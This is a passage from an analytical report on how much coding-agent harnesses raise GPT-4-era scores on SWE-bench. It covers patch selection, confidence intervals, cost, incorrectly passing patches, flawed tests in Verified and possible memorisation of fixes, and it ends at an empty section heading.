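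In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between having a correct patch and choosing it. They ran each of three harnesses ten times on Lite and also collected patches from ten different harnesses on the public leaderboard. A reviewer built on GPT-4o then chose one patch per issue without running any code.

For each patch, the reviewer received the issue, some relevant code, and the edited code before and after the change. It explained the issue and the patch, checked whether the patch changed the right place, and gave a score from 1 to 10. The system scored each patch ten times and submitted the one with the highest average.

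| Source of the ten patches | Average patch | Chosen by the reviewer | At least one correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 20.4% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 9.0% |
| Aider | 21.7% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Moatless | 15.9% | 26.3% | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| Ten different harnesses | 26.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% | 4.7% |

Agentless's average here is well below its published 27.33%, so these runs are better for measuring the gap than for ranking the harnesses. The reviewer recovered about 54% of the possible gain for Moatless, 39% for Agentless and 18% for Aider. Of the three, Aider had the most issues with at least one correct patch, but the lowest score after selection. Aider may already have filtered out easily spotted mistakes during its runs, leaving the reviewer with harder choices.

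Moatless varied most from run to run. It solved only three issues in all ten runs but 106 in at least one. After six runs, the patches chosen by the reviewer solved 26.3% of issues. Four more runs raised the share of issues with a correct patch from 32.7% to 35.3% but did not improve the reviewer's score. As with Agentless's vote, selection limited the score before the supply of correct patches did.

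Patches from different harnesses covered many more issues than repeated runs of one harness. Zhang and colleagues also combined four open-source harnesses that had scored between 26.0% and 27.3%, and the patches chosen by the reviewer scored 34.3%. But the harnesses in these groups differed in model as well as design, so the extra coverage didn't come purely from changing the software around a fixed model.

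With enough attempts, pass@k can rise far above what a harness could achieve by itself. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran Moatless 250 times per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model weaker than GPT-4o. One attempt solved 15.9% of Lite, and at least one of the 250 attempts succeeded on 56% of the issues. The model and harness stayed the same, so the whole increase came from making more attempts and using hidden tests to choose among them.

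Brown and colleagues found that curves of this kind often fit the formula exp(*ak*ᵇ), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. A curve through the two Lite scores gives about 32% for ten attempts and 50% for 100, so each tenfold increase in attempts still brings a substantial gain. Unreliable tests can inflate such results, because more attempts make it more likely that a wrong patch will pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests for 34 Lite issues, but the trend was similar after they removed those issues.

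In experiments on maths problems, where no tests were available, generating more answers did much more to produce a correct one than to help select it. As a small Llama model went from 100 to 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which voting or a scoring model selected a correct answer rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. With software, a harness can run the code to help choose, though Agentless's results suggest that this helps only as far as the tests are sound.

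Brown and colleagues also argue that several attempts with a cheap model can be better value than one with an expensive model. In Moatless, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.62% of Lite for a total of $10.80, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24.00% for $39. The comparison favours DeepSeek, because an issue counted as solved if any of DeepSeek's five patches passed the hidden tests, while GPT-4o had only one patch. If the harness had chosen one of the five at random, DeepSeek's score would have been about 16%.

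## How large were the gains once like is compared with like?

With gpt-4-1106-preview, the retrieval baseline solved 2.67% of SWE-bench Lite and CodeR solved 28.33%, or 10.6 times as many issues. GPT-4o solved 18.33% in SWE-agent and 32.00% in Agentless, or 1.75 times as many. Each comparison uses the same model version and the same issues. The first gain is much larger mainly because the retrieval baseline is a very weak harness, while SWE-agent is already a fairly good one.

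### Scores by model version and issue set

The table groups the main results by model version and issue set, so harnesses in the same group can be compared directly. Every score counts one submitted patch per issue. The last column shows how much work went into choosing that patch.

| Model version | Issue set | Harness | Reported | Resolve rate | Cost per issue | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
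| gpt-4-1106-preview | Lite | Retrieval baseline | Spring 2024 | 2.67% | $0.13 | One call |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Lite | SWE-agent | Spring 2024 | 18.00% | $2.51 | One run |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Lite | CodeR | June 2024 | 28.33% | $3.09 | One run |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | Lite | AutoCodeRover | April 2024 | 19.00% | $0.43 | One run |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Lite | SWE-agent | Mid-2024 | 18.33% | $2.53 | One run |
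| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Lite | CodeAct 1.8 | Mid-2024 | 22.00% | $1.72 | One run |
| GPT-4o | Lite | Moatless | Mid-2024 | 24.67% | $0.14 | One run |
| GPT-4o | Lite | MASAI | June 2024 | 28.33% | $1.96 | Five patches |
| GPT-4o | Lite | AutoCodeRover, June version | June 2024 | 30.67% | – | Repeated revision |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Lite | Agentless | October 2024 | 32.00% | $0.70 | 40 patches |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Full | Retrieval baseline | Spring 2024 | 1.31% | $0.13 | One call |
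| gpt-4-1106-preview | Full | SWE-agent | Spring 2024 | 12.47% | $2.46 | One run |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | Full | AutoCodeRover | April 2024 | 12.42% | $0.45 | One run |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Full | Agentless, run by OpenAI | August 2024 | 16% | – | One seed |
| GPT-4o | Full | AutoCodeRover, June version | June 2024 | 18.83% | – | Repeated revision |
| GPT-4o | Verified | SWE-agent | October 2024 | 23.20% | – | One run |
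| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Verified | Agentless, run by OpenAI | August 2024 | 33.2% | – | One seed |
| GPT-4o | Verified | AutoCodeRover | October 2024 | 38.40% | – | Repeated revision |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Verified | Agentless | October 2024 | 38.80% | – | 40 patches |

The sources differ on some details. For example, Xia and colleagues list CodeR's cost as $3.34 per issue, while its developers give $3.09. They also list MASAI at 28.00% without naming a model, although its developers say it ran on GPT-4o. These differences are too small to affect the main comparisons.

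The original AutoCodeRover is the only harness in the table that ran on gpt-4-0125-preview, so comparing it with any of the others also means comparing different models.

### How certain are the multiples?

Yang and colleagues report a "6.7-fold" improvement because SWE-agent solved 54 Lite issues and the baseline solved 8. That multiple is unstable because the baseline solved so few issues. It would have been 9.0 if the baseline had solved 6, and 5.4 if it had solved 10.

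A 95% confidence interval gives a rough range of underlying success rates that fit the observed result. One formula that works well for small counts is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of issues and *z* is 1.96. For 8 successes in 300, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.2%. SWE-agent's 18.00% is about 3.5 times the upper figure and 13 times the lower one, so the factor of 6.7 could plausibly be from 3.5 to 13. CodeR's factor of 10.6 has a range of about 5.5 to 21.

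This calculation treats SWE-agent's score as exact. A fuller one would also account for how many issues both harnesses solved. Yang and colleagues' results by project show that the baseline solved five Django issues and one each from seaborn, xarray and SymPy. SWE-agent solved no xarray issues, so the two had at most seven solved issues in common. With seven in common, the range would still be about 3.5 to 13, and with none it would be about 3.2 to 14.

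The full benchmark gives a firmer estimate because the baseline solved 30 issues there. SWE-agent solved 286, or 9.5 times as many, with a range of about 6.7 to 14. The results on both sets are therefore consistent with an improvement of roughly 7 to 13 times.

These ranges describe how the harnesses might compare on other issues of the same kind. SWE-agent's performance on the 300 issues in Lite is much less uncertain, since it solved between 52 and 56 of them in each of six runs.

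With GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 55 issues and Agentless solved 96, a factor of 1.75. Both counts are large enough to give a narrower uncertainty range for that factor, about 1.3 to 2.3 if the two results are treated as independent.

Some of the other gaps are too small to be meaningful. Most scores in the table have a standard error of 2 to 3 points on 300 issues, so SWE-agent's 18% and the original AutoCodeRover's 19% are a tie. SWE-agent was even slightly ahead on Lite, by 27.35% to 26.00%, when each harness had three attempts and an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the hidden tests.

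### Multiples, percentage points and log-odds

The size of a multiple depends heavily on the starting score. A score of 2.67% can rise by a factor of 6.7, but the same factor would take a score of 18% past 100%. Percentage points avoid this problem, but by that measure a rise from 1% to 11% counts the same as a rise from 45% to 55%, even though the first is an elevenfold increase.

Log-odds are a useful third measure. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of solved issues divided by the number of unsolved ones. The odds were 8/292, or about 0.027, with the baseline and 54/246, or about 0.22, with SWE-agent. This eightfold rise is an increase of 2.08 in log-odds. Log-odds treat successes and failures symmetrically, so a gain has the same size whether it is measured in solved or unsolved issues.

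| Change of harness | Model | Issue set | Multiple | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline to SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 6.7 | 15.3 | 2.08 |
| SWE-agent to CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 1.6 | 10.3 | 0.59 |
| Retrieval baseline to CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 10.6 | 25.7 | 2.67 |
| Retrieval baseline to SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Full | 9.5 | 11.2 | 2.37 |
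| SWE-agent to Agentless | GPT-4o | Lite | 1.75 | 13.7 | 0.74 |
| SWE-agent to Agentless | GPT-4o | Verified | 1.7 | 15.6 | 0.74 |

On every measure, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose more from the baseline to SWE-agent than from SWE-agent to CodeR. The first gain was about one and a half times the second in percentage points and about three and a half times the second in log-odds.

With GPT-4o, replacing SWE-agent with Agentless added 0.74 to the log-odds of fixing a bug on both Lite and Verified, although both harnesses scored several points higher on Verified. The exact match is luck, since the margin of error is about 0.4 on Lite and 0.3 on Verified. The similar gains are still some evidence that Agentless's advantage wasn't specific to Lite, the benchmark most designers used to compare harnesses.

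The size of the gain depends more on the choice of baseline than on the choice of measure. CodeR solved 10.6 times as many Lite issues as the retrieval baseline, but only 2.6 times as many as the plain shell agent with a demonstration, which solved 33. The larger ratio is mostly due to how poorly GPT-4 Turbo did when it could not search, run code or retry.

### Did the switch to GPT-4o raise the scores?

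The first large gains were made with GPT-4 Turbo, but the best open-source results used GPT-4o. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 SWE-bench Lite issues, and Agentless with GPT-4o solved 96. Some of that increase could have come from the change of model.

SWE-agent solved 54 issues with GPT-4 Turbo and 55 with GPT-4o. If changing the model had the same effect in every harness, it would account for one of the 42 additional issues and the harness for the other 41. Chen and colleagues also describe GPT-4o as matching GPT-4 Turbo in reasoning and coding, although they didn't test this themselves.

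This inference has limits, because a model's effect can depend on the harness. Claude 3 Opus resolved more issues than GPT-4 Turbo in the retrieval baseline (13 to 8) but fewer in SWE-agent. Changing from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 14 resolved issues in SWE-agent but only 6 in Moatless. GPT-4o could therefore have an advantage in Agentless that doesn't appear in SWE-agent, especially since Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo.

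SWE-agent also used about twice as many tokens per issue with GPT-4o as with GPT-4 Turbo, an average of 498,000 compared with 245,000. The cost was almost the same because GPT-4o was cheaper per token. GPT-4o solved one more issue with about twice the tokens, which makes it less likely that it had a large hidden advantage in this harness.

Comparisons that hold the model fixed also provide good evidence for the later gains. CodeR solved 31 more Lite issues than SWE-agent with the same version of GPT-4 Turbo, and Agentless solved 41 more than SWE-agent with GPT-4o. The inference is needed only to join the GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o series. Agentless with GPT-4o solved 12 times as many issues as the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo, but that comparison changes the model. CodeR solved 10.6 times as many as the baseline using the same model version.

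### How much of the gain came from spending more?

Two harnesses with the same weights can use very different amounts of computation. SWE-agent cost $2.51 per Lite issue, about 19 times the retrieval baseline's $0.13. Yang and colleagues give a lower estimate of 8 to 13 times, which excludes failed runs.

The published baseline makes only one call, so the factor of 6.7 combines the gain from a better interface with the gain from doing more work. Only the comparison with the plain shell agent, which cost almost as much per solved issue as SWE-agent, partly separates the two. A fairer test would give the baseline the same budget as SWE-agent, for example by letting it write 19 patches and choose one.

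Extra spending explains less of the later gains. CodeR cost 23% more per issue than SWE-agent and solved 57% more issues. Agentless cost 72% less than SWE-agent with GPT-4o and used less than a sixth as many tokens, yet it solved 75% more issues.

On Lite, the total cost divided by the number of solved issues was about $4.90 for the baseline, $13.90 for SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, and $10.90 for CodeR. It was only about $2.20 with Agentless and $0.57 with Moatless, though part of that saving came from GPT-4o's lower prices.

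Agentless also had more chances to write a correct patch. With a single patch per issue, the July version solved 1.27 times as many issues as SWE-agent with GPT-4o. The rest of the 1.75 ratio came mainly from generating many patches and choosing among them.

### OpenAI's comparison

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it cited the rise from 2.7% to 28.3% to make a point about safety testing. SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The company used it to help judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy. That level depends partly on whether the model can do software work without help.

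A bug-fixing test can underestimate a model if the harness is poor. Testing the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo only with retrieval would have missed most of what the same weights could do in CodeR seven months later.

OpenAI concluded that developers should account for outside improvements and repeat evaluations as often as needed to detect meaningful changes in capability, including after training. The GPT-4 results support this well, but they don't provide a correction factor for other models, because the gain depends on how much the first harness limits the model. For example, multiplying a new model's score by ten would make no sense if its first harness already let it search and run code.

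OpenAI also ran GPT-4o in several open-source harnesses on the full benchmark and its Lite and Verified subsets. This is close to an ideal comparison, since one team tested the same date-stamped version of the model in each harness. Agentless did best, with 33.2% on Verified and 16% on the full benchmark.

These runs still have a sizeable margin of error. OpenAI ran each harness with one random seed and default settings, or the closest documented ones, so it warned that its scores might differ from those on the official leaderboards. Its 33.2% for Agentless is 5.6 points below the 38.80% that Xia and colleagues later reported. Most of that gap could come from the October revision of Agentless, which added generated tests and solved 14 more Lite issues than the July version.

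### Devin and MentatBot

Devin, a commercial coding agent from Cognition, was the first agent to attract wide attention for its SWE-bench results. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), in March 2024 it solved 79 of 570 issues (13.86%) drawn at random from the full benchmark. Devin received only the issue and the repository, and each run could last up to 45 minutes.

Cognition compared Devin's score with 1.96% for Claude 2 using retrieval and 4.80% for Claude 2 when given the right files. Devin's score was about 7 times the lower figure and 2.9 times the higher one. Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable, because Devin could explore the repository freely. Devin also ran on different models, which Cognition didn't name in its report, so these multiples cannot measure the effect of its harness.

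Zhang, Ruan and colleagues compared SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover with Devin on the same 570 issues. Devin solved 79 (13.86%), SWE-agent 77 (13.51%) and AutoCodeRover 72 (12.63%). The standard error on a sample of this size is about 1.4 percentage points, so Devin's two-issue lead over SWE-agent is too small to be meaningful. SWE-agent, an open harness running a known version of GPT-4 Turbo, therefore did about as well as Devin, a closed product that may have been using a different model.

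Cognition's results also show why systems need the same access to tests for a fair comparison. In a separate experiment on 100 issues, Cognition gave Devin the final tests that the benchmark normally hides, and Devin solved 23%. Cognition said this result was not comparable with others on SWE-bench. Some issues could be solved only because a test showed the exact wording of an error message.

MentatBot is more useful for comparing harnesses because its listed model is GPT-4o. It solved 114 Lite issues (38.00%), about 2.1 times as many as SWE-agent with GPT-4o and 18 more than Agentless. Its lead over Agentless is suggestive but not conclusive, at about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent.

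MentatBot's patches covered all the files in the developers' fix for 69.3% of issues, compared with 69.7% for Agentless, so finding the right files more often doesn't explain its lead. It covered all the right lines slightly more often, 37.3% compared with 35.3%. It may also have written better patches or chosen better among them, but its code is closed, and Xia and colleagues list no cost for it. Its result is therefore some evidence that GPT-4o could exceed 32% on Lite, but it doesn't show which design choices made the difference or how much computation the result took.

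### Entries with undisclosed or mixed models

The highest Lite scores in Xia and colleagues' comparison came from closed systems. Eight of them beat Agentless, and of those eight only MentatBot was listed with GPT-4o as its sole model. Most of the closed systems have public final patches but no public record of each run, so outsiders can't check how the systems produced the patches.

The leaderboard rules did not require submitters to disclose how they had obtained their results, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, which covers 79 entries on Lite and 99 on Verified. The researchers had to search papers, blog posts and LinkedIn for details such as which model an entry used. They see an advantage in these rules because companies can take part without revealing trade secrets. But the missing details make many entries useless for measuring the effect of a harness.

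MarsCode, a system from ByteDance, scored 39.33% on Lite, but Xia and colleagues list no model for it, so its lead over SWE-agent with the same model is unclear. If MarsCode ran on GPT-4o, the lead was 21.0 points. If it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lead was 16.3 points, because SWE-agent scored 23.00% with that model. If it used several models or a privately trained one, neither figure compares like with like.

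Gains between versions of one company's agent can be just as hard to interpret. *UTBoost* lists two versions of Amazon's Q Developer Agent, dated 30 April and 19 July 2024, which scored 20.33% and 29.67% on Lite. The gain of 28 issues is nearly as large as CodeR's lead over SWE-agent, but it could come from the harness, the model or both, because the model isn't listed for either version.

When a system combines models, knowing which ones it uses isn't enough to isolate the harness's effect. *sota on swe bench lite*, by the developers of the Aide code editor, reports 40.3% for a group of agents using both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Xia and colleagues list Aide at 43.00%. Each model may solve issues that the other misses, and a harness can give each one the jobs it does best. To measure the effect of the harness alone, researchers would need to run the same pair of models in another harness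 or run Aide with only GPT-4o.

Aider also combined two models for its main score. Its score of 25.0% with GPT-4o alone is the better comparison for the GPT-4o scores in the table, although it too involved repeated attempts.

Even the name "GPT-4o" can refer to a model whose weights have changed. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* describes Genie, a coding assistant from the London startup Cosine that led the full benchmark by more than 30% in relative terms. Genie ran on a version of GPT-4o with further training and a larger context window. Its score can't be used to measure how much a harness adds to a fixed model, because the extra training may have taught the model how to fix bugs or use the harness's tools.

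## How many of the counted fixes were real?

A patch counts as a fix if it passes the benchmark's tests, but some passing patches are wrong. Researchers who checked passing patches by hand judged about two-thirds of AutoCodeRover's to be correct. Another team accepted only 36% of SWE-agent's as real fixes, partly because they excluded patches for issues that revealed the solution. The tests can also reject a patch that does what the issue asked. Both errors distort the scores, but they change the ratio between two harnesses' scores only if they affect one harness more than the other.

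### Wrong patches that pass and correct patches that fail

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a wrong patch for SymPy that passed SWE-bench's tests. SymPy has a mode that stores expressions without calculating them. A user reported that creating an ordinary point in this mode raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The developers corrected the faulty check. CodeStory, the company behind Aide, submitted a patch that skipped the check whenever the mode was on. This removed the reported error but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

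The tests can also reject a patch that solves the reported problem. In scikit-learn-14520, the issue about the ignored "copy" parameter, a patch that made the function respect the parameter would resolve the user's complaint but fail the hidden test, which checks for one exact warning message.

### What did reviewers find in the passing patches?

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues checked AutoCodeRover's passing patches on Lite. At least two of them examined each patch and accepted it only if it behaved the same way as the developers' fix. By that standard, AutoCodeRover had a correct patch for 51 of the 78 issues (65.4%) from three runs combined. If the same share held for the 57 issues solved in a single run, about 37 of those fixes would be correct, and the score would fall from 19.00% to about 12.4%.

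All but two of the wrong patches changed the same methods as the developers' fix, so they could still have shown a developer where to look. Some were wrong because the user had suggested a fix that the developers later rejected. In others, the model repaired only the case the user mentioned, while the developers also repaired similar cases.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did a larger review of SWE-agent's patches. They started with the 286 issues that SWE-agent and GPT-4 Turbo had solved on the full benchmark, and kept the 251 whose logs showed that every test had passed. Three reviewers independently compared each patch with the developers' fix and then discussed their disagreements.

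| Reviewers' judgement | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but different from the developers' fix | 76 | 30.3% |
| More thorough than the developers' fix | 15 | 6.0% |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.7% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 12.7% |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 | 3.6% |

Aleithan and colleagues counted only the first two groups as real fixes, which lowered SWE-agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97% (91 of 2,294 issues). Elsewhere in the paper they give 5.49%. For that figure they subtracted the 160 suspect patches from all 286, which means they also counted the 35 patches without confirming logs as correct.

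Neither figure is a good estimate of how many patches worked. A patch copied from the issue is weak evidence of the model's ability, but it can still fix the bug. If the 82 leaked solutions count as correct, 173 of the 251 patches (69%) were correct, and the score is about 7.5%. The 69% is close to the share of correct patches that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found for AutoCodeRover.

The count of leaked solutions may also be too high. Aleithan and colleagues looked for solutions in the comments as well as the issue, assuming that models receive both. In the standard set-up described by OpenAI, the model receives only the original issue text, so it couldn't have copied a solution from a later comment.

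Some of the individual judgements are doubtful too. To fix one Django issue, the developers made a set readable in reverse order by reversing the dictionary that stores its items. The reviewers marked SWE-agent's patch as incorrect because it reversed only the dictionary's keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python also yields only its keys, so the two patches should return the same items.

### Stronger tests

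SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix, so a patch can break something covered by another test file and still count as a fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the available developer tests on 877 passing patches from CodeStory and two other tools on SWE-bench Verified, and an average of 7.8% failed. In one Django issue, CodeStory's patch encoded session data in a way that Django's existing decoder couldn't handle.

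They also built PatchDiff, a program that uses a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix give different results. It found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since an issue often leaves some behaviour unspecified. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From this sample they estimated that at least 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as fixes had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

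*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes generated tests that made the checks stricter for 251 of Verified's 500 issues. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

| Study | Patches | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | AutoCodeRover, 78 Lite issues | Behaved differently from the developers' fix | 35% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | SWE-agent, 251 on the full set | Incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place | 31% |
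| Aleithan and colleagues | SWE-agent, 112 on Verified | Same standard | 22% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | SWE-agent, 54 on Lite | Same standard | 15% |
| *SWE-ABS* | Later systems, 11,041 on Verified | Failed the stronger tests | 20% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Three later tools, 877 on Verified | Certainly wrong, estimated from a sample | 11% |

The error rates range from 11% to 35% because both the standards and the patches differed. On Lite, AutoCodeRover's error rate under the strict standard was more than twice the rate that Aleithan and colleagues found for SWE-agent. That gap is weak evidence that AutoCodeRover's patches were worse, because the two sets of patches were judged by different standards.

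### Issues that give away, withhold or misstate the answer

Xia and colleagues read all 300 issues in Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact patch. Another 9.7% described every step of the solution in words. But 10.0% lacked information that a solver needed, such as the name of a function that the tests call, and 5.0% suggested a solution that differed from the developers' fix.

A cleaned subset, Lite-S, excludes issues that contained an exact patch, lacked necessary information or included a misleading suggestion. This removed 51 issues, some of which had more than one of these problems, and left 249. Lite-S still includes issues that explained the whole solution in words.

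| Harness | Model | Solved on Lite | Solved on Lite-S | Solved among the 51 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 (2.67%) | 5 (2.01%) | 3 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 54 (18.00%) | 42 (16.87%) | 12 |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | 85 (28.33%) | 71 (28.51%) | 14 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 55 (18.33%) | 45 (18.07%) | 10 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 (32.00%) | 84 (33.73%) | 12 |

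The percentages hardly changed, because the removed issues included both unusually easy and nearly impossible ones. The ratios between harnesses rose slightly. SWE-agent solved 6.75 times as many issues as the baseline on Lite and 8.4 times as many on Lite-S. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 1.75 times as many issues as SWE-agent on Lite and 1.87 times as many on Lite-S.

The change in the first ratio depends on just three baseline fixes, so it isn't evidence that the true gain was larger than 6.75. But it does make it unlikely that the better harnesses scored higher mainly by copying answers out of the issues. Lite-S uses the original tests, so it still counts wrong patches that pass them as fixes.

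### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI created Verified partly to remove problems that had unfair tests, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

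The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. One Pylint test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a valid patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't request. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, but the model is given the report of only one and tested on all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

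The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of Verified. The 362 problems OpenAI didn't choose probably include few that are impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but a model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI also labels Verified "Flawed".

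### When do the errors cancel?

Suppose a share *w* of a harness's passing patches is wrong, and the tests reject a share *r* of the correct patches it submits. Its real number of fixes is then:

counted fixes × (1 − *w*) / (1 − *r*)

If two harnesses have the same *w* and *r*, correcting for them changes both counts by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. With GPT-4o, Agentless passed the tests on 96 Lite issues and SWE-agent on 55. If 30% of each harness's passing patches were wrong (*w*) and the tests rejected 10% of its correct ones (*r*), the real numbers of fixes would be about 75 and 43. The ratio would still be 1.75, but the gap would shrink from 41 issues to 32.

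Unequal error rates change the ratio. If 35% of Agentless's passing patches were wrong but only 20% of SWE-agent's, the ratio would fall to 1.42. The lead would disappear if 43% of Agentless's passing patches were wrong and none of SWE-agent's were.

The first large gain is more sensitive to wrong patches because the baseline solved so few issues. If 31% of SWE-agent's 54 passing patches were wrong and all eight of the baseline's were right, the factor of 6.75 would fall to 4.7. If three of the baseline's eight were also wrong, the factor would instead rise to about 7.5. None of these studies reviewed the baseline's eight patches.

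Impossible issues also usually leave the ratio between two harnesses' scores unchanged. On Verified, Agentless solved 194 issues and SWE-agent 116, both with GPT-4o. If neither could solve the 82 flawed problems, their scores on the other 418 would be 46.4% and 27.8%, compared with 38.8% and 23.2% on all 500. Agentless would still have solved 1.67 times as many issues as SWE-agent.

Error rates often seem to be similar across systems, but the differences can still change the order of systems with close scores. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the developer tests, CodeStory lost 8.4% of its passing patches and OpenHands lost 7.2%. CodeStory had 1.17 times as many passing patches as OpenHands before the check and 1.16 times as many after it. *UTBoost* added tests and repaired the program that reads their results. This reduced Amazon's Q Developer Agent from 275 fixes to 268 on Verified and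 devlo from 271 to 268, leaving them tied. The corrections changed the ranks of 40.9% of entries on Lite and 24.4% on Verified.

With the tests in *SWE-ABS*, the top system on Verified fell to fifth place. Harness comparisons that depend on a few points are therefore unreliable. CodeR scored 10.6 times as high as the baseline, and a ratio that large would disappear only if scoring errors affected the two very unequally.

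Errors are least likely to cancel out between harnesses when one gets more chances to pass the scoring tests. If a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, ten independent wrong patches have about a 40% chance of including at least one that passes (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This inflates pass@k scores and the score of the AutoCodeRover variant that retried patches against the developers' tests. Agentless generates 40 patches but avoids this problem because it chooses one before the hidden tests run.

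### Had GPT-4 already seen the fixes?

The benchmark's repositories are public, and Aleithan and colleagues calculate that developers had created over 94% of the issues before the models' training data ended. For the versions they studied, the cutoff was April 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo and October 2023 for GPT-4o. The training data probably included much of the code, and perhaps some of the fixes.

OpenAI found clear signs that later models had memorized benchmark problems. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified problem for up to 15 turns, and every model reproduced specific details of at least some of them. Given a short piece of one Django issue, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition the developers had added. Gemini reproduced another issue's description and patch from little more than its ID number. These models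 came out long after the benchmark, so the results don't show how much GPT-4 had memorized.

According to Xia and colleagues, SWE-bench's creators compared issues from before and after GPT-4's training cutoff and found no significant difference in its success rate. This is weak evidence against memorization, because GPT-4 solved so few issues in the original experiments that even a large difference could have gone unnoticed. The SWE-agent patches are somewhat better evidence against exact copying, because the reviewers judged 91 of them correct but different from the developers' fix. But a model could remember which function the developers changed without remembering the new code.

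Changing the harness doesn't change what a fixed model memorized in training, but a better harness may let the model use more of it. In the retrieval baseline, a model that has memorized a fix can still fail because the right file wasn't retrieved or because its patch has the wrong line counts. In SWE-agent, it can search for the function it memorized and edit it directly.

Suppose GPT-4 Turbo had memorized the fixes for 20 Lite issues. If SWE-agent got all 20 right and the baseline got none, their scores on the other issues would be 34 and 8, and the ratio of SWE-agent's score to the baseline's would fall from 6.75 to 4.3. If SWE-agent instead helped equally with memorized and unfamiliar issues, excluding the memorized ones wouldn't change the ratio. Memorization could therefore explain most of the gain only if GPT-4 Turbo had memorized many fixes and had much more trouble using them in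 the baseline.

### A test on newer issues

Aleithan and colleagues tested this more directly by collecting 548 issues dated after October 2023, by which time the training data of all their models had ended. They used the same projects except Django, which doesn't track its issues on GitHub, and removed issues that contained a solution. Then they reviewed the passing patches by hand.

| Harness | Model | Correct fixes | Corrected score |
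|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 4 | 0.73% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 3 | 0.55% |
| AutoCodeRover, June 2024 version | GPT-4o | 21 | 3.83% |

This is the most serious evidence against the first large gain. With the same model, SWE-agent did no better than the baseline. The numbers are tiny, but they would be unlikely if SWE-agent's true fix rate were much more than four times the baseline's. If the result is sound, SWE-agent's large lead on the original benchmark came partly from something about those issues, possibly including memorised code.

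However, there are reasons to doubt the scoring. In 16 of the baseline's 23 passing patches, and in 14 of SWE-agent's, the model changed different files or functions than the developers did. Edits in unrelated places should rarely make a failing test pass, so either some tests didn't check the fix or the reviewers rejected valid alternatives. The paper also gives SWE-agent's total as 32 passing patches, but the categories it sorts them into add up to 20.

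The absence of Django also matters, since Django supplied 30 of the 54 issues SWE-agent solved on Lite. It can't explain the whole fall, because SWE-agent still solved about 13% of the issues from Lite's other projects. Lite's issues are easier than usual, which may explain some of the rest. AutoCodeRover correctly fixed 21 of the new issues, so a different system could do much better on them, but its newer model may account for part of the improvement.

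### Did designers tune their harnesses to the benchmark?

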